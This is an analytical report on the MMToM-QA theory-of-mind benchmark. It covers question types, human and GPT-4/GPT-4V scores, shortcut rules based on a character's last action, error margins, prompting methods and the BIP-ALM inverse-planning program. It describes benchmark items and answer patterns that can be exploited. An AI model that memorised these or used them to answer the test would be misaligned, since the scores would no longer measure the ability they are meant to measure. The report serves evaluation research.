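| Also everything the character has seen so far | 300 | 262.5 to 300 | 94% to 100% |

The last action alone distinguishes type 1.3 from the other belief questions, and the contents of the container the character just closed determine the answer to type 2.3. A program that kept a list of everything the character had seen could also answer type 2.1. The last row gives a range because of type 2.4. The program could answer every question of that type from the rules if the wrong option is always something the character has seen, as it was for William. Otherwise, it would have to guess.

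In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion about MMToM-QA. They looked for shortcuts in eight theory-of-mind tests by showing a language model a small sample of solved questions and asking it to suggest simple rules. They turned each suggestion into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same test. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by a statistically significant margin of at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether features such as an option's length were linked to the right answer. Four of the eight tests had shortcuts, including ToMi, the set of template stories from 2019, but MMToM-QA passed both checks.

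If the deduction above is right, the last-action rules beat guessing by about 38 points and should have failed it. The most likely explanation is that the language model never suggested them. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, and acknowledge that some may go undetected.

Their results also suggest that these rules aren't easy to learn. They trained a fairly small multimodal model on 80% of the MMToM-QA questions and tested it on the rest. Training on the correct answers raised its score from 45% to 74%. Having the model reason in writing first and rewarding it for correct answers raised the score to 83%. Both results are below the 88% that the last-action rules would give. The model trained the second way still averaged 81% in unfamiliar settings such as a medieval castle or a spaceship. A rule about who is about to open what would work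 just as well in those settings, though Zhong and colleagues see the result as a sign that the model had learned to reason about minds in a general way.

It is also debatable whether such rules are shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues report that one shortcut in ToMi is to name the last container when asked where an object "really" is. That is the correct way to answer, but their method doesn't distinguish it from a trick because it measures only how often a rule succeeds. The MMToM-QA rules are similar, since people usually look for things where they expect to find them, and they leave behind things they don't want. Someone who applied these rules to the woman in the kitchen would be using a simple form of theory of mind. *UserHarness* (2026), a method for helping AI agents keep track of what a user believes and wants, handles MMToM-QA in much the same way, by checking whether a belief, a goal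 and an action are consistent.

How a model learned the rules therefore affects what its score shows. A model tested zero-shot has seen no solved questions, so it can't have learned from them that "inside" is right for two thirds of the belief questions. If it does well, it has probably found the relevant action in a long description and applied some general knowledge of how people search. A model trained on solved questions could have learned only the pattern of answers. A high score wouldn't show that either model can follow a belief as it changes, because no question requires it to say what the character thought earlier or how sure she is.

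The scores for each question type are more informative than the total. A model that always answered with each object's actual location would get every type 1.1 question right and every type 1.2 question wrong. A model that always answered "inside" would get both types right but every type 1.3 question wrong. Only a model that does well on all three types has avoided both mistakes, though it could still be using the last-action rule.

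Questions that break the pattern would be a better check. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) offers some evidence from written stories. Language models did significantly worse on ToMi, which includes altered stories in which the usual answer is wrong, than on a set of only standard false-belief stories. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

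Type 2.2 would be easy to alter in this way. If the question supposed that Mark thinks there *is* a water glass in the seventh cabinet, the invented figures would give a 64% probability that he wants the water glass, and the right answer would change. The test could then give a model credit only if it got both versions right, as in BigToM. Types 1.1 and 1.2 are harder to reverse, because someone who wants wine and opens the fridge nearly always expects to find wine there. The simulator would need characters who open a fridge for some other reason, such as putting the milk away.

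## The first results: text, video and both, 2024

Jin and colleagues asked each MMToM-QA question under three conditions. In the text-only condition, a person or model reads a description of the apartment and of the search so far. In the video-only condition, they watch the search up to the same moment, and in the combined condition they get both. The question and its two options always appear in writing, so someone in the video-only condition still reads, for example, that Mark supposedly thinks there is no water glass in the seventh cabinet. Random guessing would average 50% in all three conditions.

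Comparing scores across the conditions helps show which information they depend on, because the contents of closed containers appear only in the description, while what the character walks past appears mostly in the video.

Models had to answer zero-shot, which was already common practice. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) also tested models this way, following several other recent studies. The rules allow training, but only on behaviour, using the 1,000 extra videos and the simulator's records of them.

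Most models in the first comparison had no such training. The researchers prompted them directly, giving each model the material and the question and taking its answer, with no added inference program. They tested four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on text alone, and four multimodal models, including GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on video alone and on video with text. Because GPT-4V was not tested on text alone, the nearest substitute is the text-only score of GPT-4, a slightly different model.

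### What people could answer

For a human baseline, Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and drew 120 of the 600 questions at random. Five people answered each question in each of the three conditions. People were right 93.0% of the time with both text and video, 82.5% with text only and 68.9% with video only.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for people, GPT-4 and GPT-4V. These are 2024 results, and both models are now long out of date.

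| Question type | People, text | People, video | People, both | GPT-4, text | GPT-4V, video | GPT-4V, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 96.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.2 False belief | 95.8 | 64.3 | 96.7 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | 81.3 | 86.4 | 100 | 77.0 | 39.0 | 59.0 |
| 2.1 Goal given true belief | 85.8 | 58.5 | 90.0 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 56.0 |
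| 2.2 Goal given false belief | 76.7 | 60.0 | 91.7 | 42.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 2.3 Goal given updated belief | 65.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 2.7 | 48.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.4 Goal given future actions | 68.3 | 63.3 | 88.9 | 42.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Overall | 82.5 | 68.9 | 93.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 45.0 |

Jin and colleagues report an overall score of 44.0 for GPT-4V in the combined condition. Their scores by question type average 45.0, and this report uses that average.

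On questions about true and false beliefs, people did as well with the text alone as with both text and video. The text states that Elizabeth is preparing to open the fridge, and little else matters for answering these questions. With the video alone, people scored only 64% to 69%, perhaps because they couldn't always tell which container the character was walking to or whether she was about to open it.

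On belief-tracking questions, by contrast, people scored 81% from text, 86% from video and 100% from both. The video shows that Charles walked past the fridge, while the text lists exactly what he opened, and people evidently used both. *MuMA-ToM* (2024), which introduced a later test, criticized MMToM-QA because its text and video each covered the whole activity, making it hard to tell what only one of them could provide. The belief-tracking scores partly answer this criticism, but it is fair for the true-belief and false-belief questions, where the video added nothing to people's scores.

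People also did better from video than from text on goals after an updated belief, by 77% to 65%. In a video, the viewer sees the cabinet open with the chips inside, then sees Mary close it. A reader has to go back to the list of contents to learn what she left behind. But the human sample is small. A fifth of the questions would include about 15 of this type, or 75 answers in each condition, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points. The five-point advantage for video in belief tracking is even less certain. The figures do show that people lose little or nothing on these two types when they have only the video, whereas they lose 27 points on true beliefs.

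People apparently didn't use the answer patterns that follow from the definitions of the question types. Type 2.2 questions can be answered from the question alone, but people in the video-only condition got only 60% of them right. They scored 68.9% overall in that condition, only slightly above the 65% that a program could expect from applying those patterns to the question and options alone.

### What happened when GPT-4V got the text

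GPT-4V scored 46% from the video alone and 45% when it also had the text. Adding the text led to large gains and losses that almost cancelled out.

With the text, GPT-4V's score rose from 64% to 94% on true beliefs (30 more correct answers) and from 39% to 59% on belief tracking (20 more). It fell from 34% to 13% on false beliefs (21 fewer) and from 48% to 4% on goals after an updated belief (33 fewer). Its scores on the other three question types hardly changed. Overall, it answered 270 questions correctly, down from 276.

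The text explains both the gain on true beliefs and the loss on false beliefs. It states what is really in the container, and a model that repeats this fact is right when the belief is true and wrong when it is false. GPT-4V's answers matched the real contents in 130 of these 200 questions with video alone and in 181 with both video and text. GPT-4, with text alone, matched them in 185.

GPT-4V scored 94% on true beliefs and 13% on false beliefs because it reported the facts in both cases, so the 94% is not evidence that it understood what Elizabeth was thinking. People scored about 96% on both types, which they could not have done by reporting the facts alone.

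### How much could be luck

Any score from a limited number of questions is uncertain. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, which gives the following margins for a model that guesses.

| Number of questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
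|---|---|---|
| 75 (one type of goal question) | 5.8 points | ±11.3 points |
| 100 (one type of belief question) | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 600 (the whole test) | 2.0 points | ±4.0 points |

The margin for a difference between two scores is larger, about 14 points for 100 questions and 16 for 75. GPT-4V's four large changes all exceed these margins. The changes on the other three types are four points at most and could easily be luck.

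GPT-4 scored 97% on one type of question and 3% on another, which guessing would not produce, yet its overall score of 48% was within four points of the 50% expected from guessing. The totals on this test can therefore mislead, at least for models whose high scores on some types of question offset low scores on others. Some of the weaker models may have been guessing. Llama 2, a small language model from Meta, scored 50.3% overall from the text, and none of its seven scores by type was far outside the margins in the table.

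The formula also assumes that each question is an independent trial. MMToM-QA takes its 600 questions from 134 videos, or about 4.5 per video, and a model that misreads one episode may get several questions wrong. Ignoring this grouping can make a result look more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

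The problem seems milder here. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, compared two methods on MMToM-QA and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes instead of single questions. Their 95% margins for the difference in overall score were about five to six points either way. Even if the margins for single question types were twice as wide as in the table, GPT-4V's drop from 48% to 4% would far exceed them.

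### Why a score can be worse than guessing

GPT-4V scored 13% on false beliefs and 4% on updated beliefs. Confusion or lack of information can't explain these scores, because either would lead to scores near 50% on two-option questions. A guesser would get 13 or fewer out of 100 right less than once in a trillion attempts. The model must have distinguished the options and consistently preferred the wrong one.

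These scores suggest that the model read the text well. The text for a question averages 1,595 tokens (words or pieces of words) and lists the contents of a dozen or more containers. The model had to find the container that mattered and read its contents correctly, but it then drew the wrong conclusion about the character.

A model can also score very low because it gives no usable answer. LLaVA, a multimodal model that scored 43.5% in the combined condition, fell to 3.8% when Jin and colleagues put one solved example in its prompt, because it often failed to choose either option. This is unlikely to explain GPT-4's 3% on updated beliefs, because GPT-4 got 48% right on the questions about a goal given a true belief, which have exactly the same wording.

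Jin and colleagues think GPT-4 and GPT-4V fail on false beliefs because they understand the true state of the apartment from the text but confuse it with what the character believes. They hypothesize that the models fail on updated beliefs because they assume the goal must be one of the objects in the container the character opened. For example, if Mary opens a cabinet containing chips, the models would infer that she wants the chips and overlook that she closed the cabinet without taking them.

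The explanation for false beliefs needs qualifying, because GPT-4 could distinguish beliefs from facts in other tests. In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, it scored 93% on ToMi, the set of template stories from 2019. In a ToMi story, the reader can infer a belief from what a person saw. In MMToM-QA, Jennifer has never looked in the cabinet, and the only evidence that she expects a cupcake there is that she is about to open it. In BigToM, too, GPT-4 was far better at inferring beliefs from what people saw than from what they did. It seems to have trouble reasoning backwards from an action to a belief, and to answer according to the facts when it can't. Its training data probably also included stories like those in ToMi, which may have helped its score on that test.

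The errors on goals might also have a simpler cause than the one Jin and colleagues propose. A model that picks the object most recently linked to a container would choose the chips for Mary. It would also get type 2.2 wrong, since the question itself mentions a water glass and the seventh cabinet, and the water glass is the wrong answer. GPT-4V scored 26.7% on that type both with and without the text, which would make sense if the question's wording misled it, because that wording is the same in both conditions.

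This account doesn't easily explain the results on type 2.1 questions, where the right answer is an object in the container that the character is walking towards. A model with this habit should do well on these questions, but GPT-4 and GPT-4V scored about 50%. In the example with James, the cabinet contains both wine and apples, so the habit wouldn't favour either answer. If many type 2.1 questions are like this, the simpler account could still be right.

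GPT-4 made the same kinds of errors on the 120 extra questions where people controlled the character, so the errors don't depend on the planning program that controls the characters in the other questions. Given only the text, it correctly answered all of the true-belief questions, 32% of the false-belief questions and 13% of the updated-belief questions. There are fewer than 20 questions of each type, so only the general pattern is meaningful.

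Some later models don't share the pattern. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues ran text-only tests on DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. The models scored much closer to chance on both types. But in October 2026, Liao and colleagues still found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open multimodal model, scored 1.3% on updated beliefs.

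### Eight frames from each clip

People watched the videos, but GPT-4V received only eight frames, evenly spaced through each clip. The clips average 1,902 frames per question and roughly 41 frames per action, so GPT-4V received about one frame in 238, or one for every six actions. A character can walk to a cabinet, open it and close it again between two of those frames.

A model may learn from such a sample that a woman was in the living room and later in the kitchen. It can't reliably learn which cabinets she opened, and several question types depend on that. The other multimodal models received 6 frames (LLaVA), 16 (InstructBLIP) and 30 (Video-LLaMA 2). Models given more frames didn't clearly do better. Video-LLaMA 2 scored 46.0% from the video, the same as GPT-4V, but it was a weaker model, so its score is little evidence of how GPT-4V would have done with 30 frames.

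In the video-only condition, people scored 69% and GPT-4V scored 46%. This gap is poor evidence about reasoning because people watched the whole search, while the model received only a few moments of it. Even a model with perfect theory of mind could have failed many of these questions for lack of information.

The text-only condition is a better test of reasoning, as long as the text contains what a reader needs. People scored 96% on false beliefs from the text alone, so it contains enough for those questions, and GPT-4's 12% can't be due to poor vision. For belief tracking and future actions, people scored 81% and 68% from the text, against 100% and 89% with the video added, so part of any model's shortfall there may come from missing information. For updated beliefs, people scored 65% from the text, but missing information would push a model's score towards 50%, so it doesn't by itself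 explain GPT-4's 3%.

With video only, GPT-4V scored 64% on true beliefs and 34% on false beliefs, which is odd because the container is closed in both cases and the videos should look much the same. People scored 69% and 64%, a difference small enough to be luck. GPT-4V must have had some clue to the contents, possibly from the question rather than the video. It may have relied on general knowledge, for instance that wine is likely to be in a fridge, and objects in the simulated apartments may be somewhat more common in likely places.

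Jin and colleagues could have checked this by asking the questions without the text or video, but they report no such condition. Newer tests often include one. *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, gave two models 1,000 questions under several conditions. One, a Qwen model, scored 64.0 from the questions and answer options alone, 73.4 with the pictures added, and 76.5 with the pictures and a transcript of the speech, so most of its score didn't depend on the video. A similar check on MMToM-QA would have been especially useful because the wording of its questions reveals so much.

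### Did GPT-4V combine the two sources?

People scored ten points higher with the video and text than with the text alone. GPT-4V showed no sign of such a gain. On most question types, its scores with both sources were close to GPT-4's scores with the text alone, including very high scores on true beliefs and very low ones on false and updated beliefs. The largest difference was in belief tracking, where the video most clearly helped people. GPT-4V scored 59% on this type with both sources, while GPT-4 scored 77% with only the text.

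GPT-4V seems to have relied on the text and made little use of the pictures, which may have been sensible with eight frames. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4V was worse than GPT-4 at using long descriptions. Only a text-only test of GPT-4V could have settled this.

Models also have trouble combining sources on tasks that don't involve questions about minds. *MCIF* (2025) tested multimodal models on tasks such as translating, summarising and answering questions about recorded scientific talks. Models given both speech and video often did no better than when given only one, and sometimes did worse.

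### Captions, examples and reasoning step by step

Jin and colleagues tried several ways to raise the scores. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4 answered correctly. The first column repeats its zero-shot scores from the text alone. The second adds captions of the video, and the other three use only the text.

| Question type | Text alone | With video captions | One solved example | Two solved examples | Reasoning step by step |
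|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| 1.2 False belief | 12.0 | 37.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | 77.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 82.0 |
| 2.1 Goal given true belief | 48.0 | 49.3 | 61.3 | 72.0 | 49.3 |
| 2.2 Goal given false belief | 42.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 2.3 Goal given updated belief | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 Goal given future actions | 42.7 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
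| Overall | 48.0 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 66.2 | 44.7 |

Video-LLaMA 2 wrote the captions, which the researchers added to GPT-4's prompt. Researchers still use this method to find out how much of a video test a text-only model can answer from a description. For *MMOU* (2026), a test on long real-world videos, one model describes the sound, another describes the pictures, and a text-only model answers the questions from the merged description.

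With captions, GPT-4's overall score rose from 48% to 56%, compared with 45% for GPT-4V with both text and video. Jin and colleagues concluded that captions can give GPT-4 useful visual information and that GPT-4V still lacked strong visual capacity.

The scores by question type only partly support this. The largest gain, from 12% to 37%, was on false beliefs, where people got no benefit from the video. On future actions, which Jin and colleagues designed to depend on where the character is heading, the gain was five points and could be due to chance. With the captions but not the description, GPT-4 scored 40.5%, less than GPT-4V scored from its eight frames. The captions may have helped mainly by changing the prompt, for example by drawing attention to what the character was doing and away from the list of contents.

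Some trials deliberately departed from the zero-shot rule by giving the models solved examples. Jin and colleagues report that almost none of the models improved meaningfully, and that GPT-4, working from the text, improved only on simple question types such as belief tracking. This understates GPT-4's improvement. With two examples, its overall score rose by 18 points, to 66%, and its score on questions about goals given a false belief rose from 43% to 100%.

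The two examples may have shown GPT-4 how to interpret a supposition such as "Mark thinks there isn't a water glass inside", though they can't have taught it much about minds. If one of them was a question of this type, GPT-4 could also have scored 100% by copying its pattern. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4 did this or understood the question.

GPT-4 may have copied a pattern in the examples, in which case the rule against giving examples is justified. But if the examples only cleared up a misunderstanding, its zero-shot score of 43% understated its ability. A fairer test would take the examples from one question type and the test questions from another, which would show the model the format without revealing the pattern.

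GPT-4 answered two of the 75 questions on updated beliefs correctly without examples, and none after seeing two examples of how to answer. Examples didn't reliably help GPT-4V either. When it was given both text and video, its overall score rose to 54.5% with one example but fell back to 48.5% with two, and its score on false beliefs dropped to 7%.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't help either. Most scores barely changed, and its score on goals given a false belief fell from 43% to 5%. When GPT-4 also had captions, step-by-step reasoning raised its score on false beliefs from 37% to 49% but lowered its score on true beliefs from 98% to 59%. It was reporting the facts less consistently and had moved closer to guessing.

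Two published methods for improving theory of mind gave mixed results. SimToM has the model filter the text down to what the character knows before answering the question. It raised GPT-4's overall score from 48% to 52.5%. SymbolicToM, as Jin and colleagues applied it, keeps only the sentences that mention the relevant objects. It raised the overall score to 63% and the score on false beliefs from 12% to 61%. In a false-belief question, the sentence listing what is in the container doesn't mention the object, so this filter would normally remove that sentence, leaving the model with no direct statement that contradicts the character's belief. This may explain the gain better than improved reasoning does. On updated beliefs, GPT-4 with SymbolicToM scored 0%.

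### Training on behaviour

Jin and colleagues also tried the training that the rules allow. They turned the 1,000 extra videos into 7,088 exercises in which a model sees eight frames of a clip and describes either the apartment or what the character is doing. They trained Video-LLaMA 2 on these exercises and then gave it the test.

After training, the model's overall score rose from 40.2% to 47.5% with text and video, and from 46.0% to 50.2% with video alone, but this was still no better than guessing. With both sources, its score on true beliefs rose from 36% to 61%, while its score on belief tracking fell from 52% to 42%.

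These scores can't show whether the model learned to describe the clips accurately but failed to infer anything about the character's mind, or never learned to describe them well. The exercises also contained nothing about goals or beliefs, although the simulator had recorded both. Jin and colleagues used those records to train a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given goal and belief is to take a given action. An inverse-planning program using that model scored about 76% in the combined condition.

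## An inverse-planning program as a comparison, 2024

The program that scored about 76% is BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), which Jin and colleagues published with MMToM-QA. It converts the video and text into a list of facts, then calculates which of the two answers makes the character's actions more probable. Because it extracts the facts and reasons about them in separate steps, its scores give some evidence of what the questions require.

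### From video and text to one record

The visual part of the program starts with masks that mark each object's pixels. It adds depth and camera data to place each object in three dimensions and draw a box around it. It then uses the boxes and the character's body pose to build a scene graph, whose links show when one thing is inside or close to another. It can detect that a fridge is open because the box around it changes size.

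GPT-4 converts the text description into predicates, short formal statements such as *In(apple, fridge)*, and a list of actions such as "walk towards kitchen". GPT-4 had earlier polished the simulator's clumsy templates into readable English, so this step largely reverses that work. It also extracts two hypotheses from the question, each made up of a goal and a belief, but doesn't choose between them. For the question about Elizabeth and the fridge, both hypotheses have wine as the goal, but one includes the belief *In(wine, fridge)* and the other includes its negation.

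The program then merges the two sources. It matches the actions in the text with those in the video, cuts the video into one interval per action, and updates the facts after each interval. If the sources conflict, it keeps the predicate from the text, because Jin and colleagues expected vision to make more mistakes. In these experiments the text may have had more mistakes, because the masks came directly from the simulator, while GPT-4's rewriting sometimes changed the facts, as it did with the remote control in one of Elizabeth's episodes.

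In one published example, the program predicts a woman's next action correctly only when it combines the video and text. The video shows her close to a microwave but doesn't show where the cupcake is, so from the video alone the program guesses that she'll look somewhere else, such as a cabinet. The text says the cupcake is in the microwave but doesn't say that she is near it, so from the text alone the program predicts that she'll walk towards it. With both, it predicts that she'll open the microwave, which she does.

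### The likelihood ratio

To compare the hypotheses, the program calculates

*R* = [*π(aₜ | g₁, b₁)* ÷ *π(aₜ | g₂, b₂)*] × [*P(b₁ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)* ÷ *P(b₂ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)*] × ∏ [*π(aₖ | g₁, b̂ₖ)* ÷ *π(aₖ | g₂, b̂ₖ)*]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *R* is the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second, given everything observed;
- *t* is the latest step and *k* is any earlier one, and ∏ means that the program multiplies the ratios for all the earlier steps together;
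- *a* is the character's action at a step, and *s* is the state of the apartment;
- *g₁* and *g₂* are the goals in the two hypotheses, and *b₁* and *b₂* are the beliefs they attribute to her at step *t*;
- *b̂* is the program's own estimate of her belief at an earlier step, based on what she had been able to see;
- *π(a | g, b)* is the probability that someone with goal *g* and belief *b* takes action *a*;
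- *P(b | b̂, s)* is the probability that she now holds belief *b*, given her estimated earlier belief and the current state.

The first bracket covers her latest action, the second covers whether each belief fits what she has seen, and the third covers her earlier actions. The formula treats the two goals as equally likely at the start, so the first hypothesis has a probability of *R* ÷ (*R* + 1).

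In a belief question, both hypotheses have the same goal, so every ratio in the third bracket is 1 and the bracket has no effect. Earlier actions matter only because they determine which places the character has already checked. Jin and colleagues intended the belief-tracking questions to require the whole search, yet their program gets 85% of them right with a formula that scores only the latest action, given what the character has seen. This supports the earlier deduction that the last action is enough to identify the answer.

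### Action probabilities from a small language model

The hardest quantity to calculate is *π*. Earlier inverse-planning programs ran a planner or trained an agent by trial and error, which becomes slow in an apartment with many objects and containers. BIP-ALM instead uses a small language model, either GPT-J (6 billion parameters) or Llama 2 (7 billion). The prompt contains a goal, the state of the apartment and a list of places where the character might expect to find the object. The program then reads the probability that the model assigns to the action the character took.

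Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned the language models on 20,000 samples from the simulator's records of the 1,000 extra videos. Each sample contained a state, a belief and a goal, and the models learned to predict the action that followed. The samples contained no test questions, so BIP-ALM followed the zero-shot rule.

The list of places leaves out how likely a character thinks each place is. This loses no information for planned characters, because they start with equal probabilities and each look only rules places out, so the remaining places stay equally likely. But a real person might think wine is much more likely to be in the fridge than in the oven, and the list can't represent that.

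The program represents the belief that there is no water glass in the microwave by removing the microwave from its list of places. For the opposite belief, it keeps the microwave and removes some other place. According to Jin and colleagues, the program infers that she thinks the glass could be in the microwave if removing the microwave makes her action less probable than removing any other place would.

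This rule is biased towards "not inside". Suppose there are ten possible places and the list has no effect on the language model's probabilities, which vary at random. The microwave would rank lowest only one time in ten, and the program would answer "not inside" the other nine times. This bias may partly explain why, before fine-tuning, the Llama 2 version got 96% of belief-tracking questions right but only 56% on true beliefs and 46% on false beliefs.

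### The microwave and the oven

Jin and colleagues published two calculations from the fine-tuned Llama 2 version. In the first, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. If she wants a water glass, does she think there is one inside? The right answer is yes, although her belief is false. The program calculated that her action was 1.82 times as probable if she thinks the microwave contains a glass than if she thinks it doesn't. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she thinks there is a glass inside is 1.82 ÷ 2.82, or about 65%, and the probability that she thinks there isn't is about 35%. GPT-4 chose the wrong answer.

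In the second, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. The question is whether she wants a salmon or a plate, and the right answer is the salmon. The program multiplied the ratios for two actions, opening the oven and closing it, and got 1.32 in favour of the salmon. With equal starting probabilities, this gives the salmon about 57% and the plate 43%.

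Both answers are correct, but the margins are much narrower than they should be. A character controlled by the planner has no reason to open the microwave if she thinks there is no glass in it, and if she wants a plate, she takes it when she sees it. An accurate model of the planner would therefore give very large ratios in both cases. The test gives full credit for choosing the more probable option, so a correct answer given a probability of 57% counts as much as one given 99%.

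The oven calculation also contains a mistake that partly explains its small ratio. According to Jin and colleagues, the program initially assigns a higher probability to Karen opening the oven if she wants a plate, because there is a plate inside. Karen can't see into a closed oven, so if she has seen neither object elsewhere, she should be equally likely to open it whichever one she wants, and the ratio for that action should be 1. If, hypothetically, the program made opening the oven 10% more probable for the plate, the ratio for closing it would have to be 1.45 to bring the product up to 1.32.

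The language model can make this mistake because its prompt includes the true state of the apartment. GPT-4 confuses fact and belief similarly but much more severely. The effect also appears in the scores. With both video and text, the fine-tuned Llama 2 version got 88% of true-belief questions right and 68% of false-belief ones, although in both types the character is about to open a closed container. With only the video, which doesn't reveal the contents, the gap shrank from 20 points to six. In the cupcake example, too, the program predicts that the woman will walk to the microwave partly because the cupcake is really there, which she may not know.

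Small errors can matter more in goal questions, where the program multiplies ratios over the whole search. If each of 14 earlier actions favoured the wrong goal by 2%, the errors would combine to a factor of 1.32 and cancel an advantage as large as the one in Karen's case.

### What the formula and the training each contributed

The table shows overall scores on MMToM-QA. In the rows marked "alone", the language model answered the questions directly.

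| Method | Text only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 50.3 | – | – |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2, not fine-tuned | 60.5 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-J alone | 50.7 | – | – |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, not fine-tuned | 61.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, fine-tuned | 71.7 | 59.7 | 75.3 |

Each small model scored about as well as guessing when it worked alone from text. Using it inside the program added about ten points, and fine-tuning added about ten more. The first gain comes partly from the formula and partly from GPT-4, which reads the long description for the program, while a small model working alone has to read it itself. But GPT-4 scored only 48% alone, and combining its reading with a small model's action probabilities worked better than using either model alone.

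Fine-tuning helped much more on some questions than on others. These are the scores with both video and text:

| Question type | Llama 2 version, not fine-tuned | Llama 2 version, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 56.0 | 88.0 | 95.8 |
| 1.2 False belief | 46.0 | 68.0 | 96.7 |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | 96.0 | 85.0 | 100 |
| 2.1 Goal given true belief | 66.7 | 62.7 | 90.0 |
| 2.2 Goal given false belief | 48.0 | 77.3 | 91.7 |
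| 2.3 Goal given updated belief | 29.3 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| 2.4 Goal given future actions | 69.3 | 80.0 | 88.9 |

Fine-tuning helped most on questions about updated beliefs, the type that includes Karen's case. Without it, the program did worse than guessing on these questions, as GPT-4 did. The oven calculation suggests why. If the language model favours the plate when Karen opens the oven, and gives too low a probability to her taking a plate she wants, then her closing the oven provides too little evidence to correct the first error. Fine-tuning on the simulator's records would train the model to predict that characters take what they want and close containers that hold nothing useful.

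Larger language models don't remove the need for this training. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the same formula with nine models without this training, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. Eight of them scored between 13% and 25% on updated beliefs, including the largest, which got 21% on those questions and 69% overall. The ninth, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 63% on updated beliefs. Jin and colleagues had measured 29% for that model, so scores on a single question type evidently depend on details of the set-up.

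Zhang and colleagues then found a way to use the training without retraining the largest model. They fine-tuned a small model on the simulator's records, measured how much this raised or lowered its probability for each action, and changed the large model's probabilities by the same factors. The large model's score on updated beliefs rose to about 76%, and its overall score to 81.3%. It had apparently lacked information about how these characters behave, which the small model could supply.

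A later comparison by Liao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It lists BIP-ALM at 56% with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and GPT-4o alone at 44%. The program added 12 points, but the result is still 20 points below what Jin and colleagues got with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

Even with fine-tuning, BIP-ALM scored below the 88% that simple rules about the last action would achieve if the earlier deduction is right. The questions may therefore be easier than the program's method suggests. Its 80% score on questions about future actions also points to this. Jin and colleagues designed those questions to depend on where the character is heading, but BIP-ALM doesn't represent paths or directions, so it must have answered most of them in some other way, probably by using what the character had already seen and left behind.

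### Searches steered by people

BIP-ALM learned from characters controlled by the same planning program as those in the main test. To check whether it also works for people's behaviour, Jin and colleagues used the 40 videos that people had steered. The apartments in these videos appeared in neither the training data nor the main test, and the three people hadn't used the system before. These are the overall scores on the 120 questions:

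| Method | Text only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 63.1 | 77.0 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, fine-tuned | 62.6 | 59.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4 (text) or GPT-4V (video) | 50.9 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

With both sources, the Llama 2 version scored 77.0%, almost the same as its 76.7% on the main test. Its score should have fallen if it had relied on quirks of the planner, such as the odd order in which planned characters sometimes search. Its 28-point lead over GPT-4V is also too large to be luck. For 120 independent questions, the 95% margin for the difference would be about 12 points, and the lead is more than twice that. But there are only 15 to 25 questions of each type, so the results by type are much less certain.

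This is good evidence that the program can handle new apartments and searches that a person directs. It is weaker evidence about people's behaviour in general, because the three people were still looking for assigned objects in a simulator that allows only a small set of actions. Jin and colleagues also generated the questions by the same method as before, so if a person didn't act as the planner predicts, the official answer could have been wrong about her.

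### How fair was the comparison?

BIP-ALM had a large advantage in the conditions with video. It received object masks and body poses from the simulator's records, along with depth and camera data, so it didn't have to recognise a wine glass or work out where a person's body was. GPT-4V had to recognise everything in its eight ordinary frames. Jin and colleagues disclose that they used the simulator's masks and poses, and say they plan to test the program with ordinary computer-vision software. Until someone runs that test, BIP-ALM's lead over GPT-4V in these conditions can't be attributed to better reasoning alone.

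The same problem affects the claim that BIP-ALM combines video and text well. Adding the video raised the Llama 2 version's score from 70.5% to 76.7%, with all of the gain on goal questions. This shows that the video contains useful information for someone who can already identify everything in it, but not that the program could extract that information from ordinary pictures.

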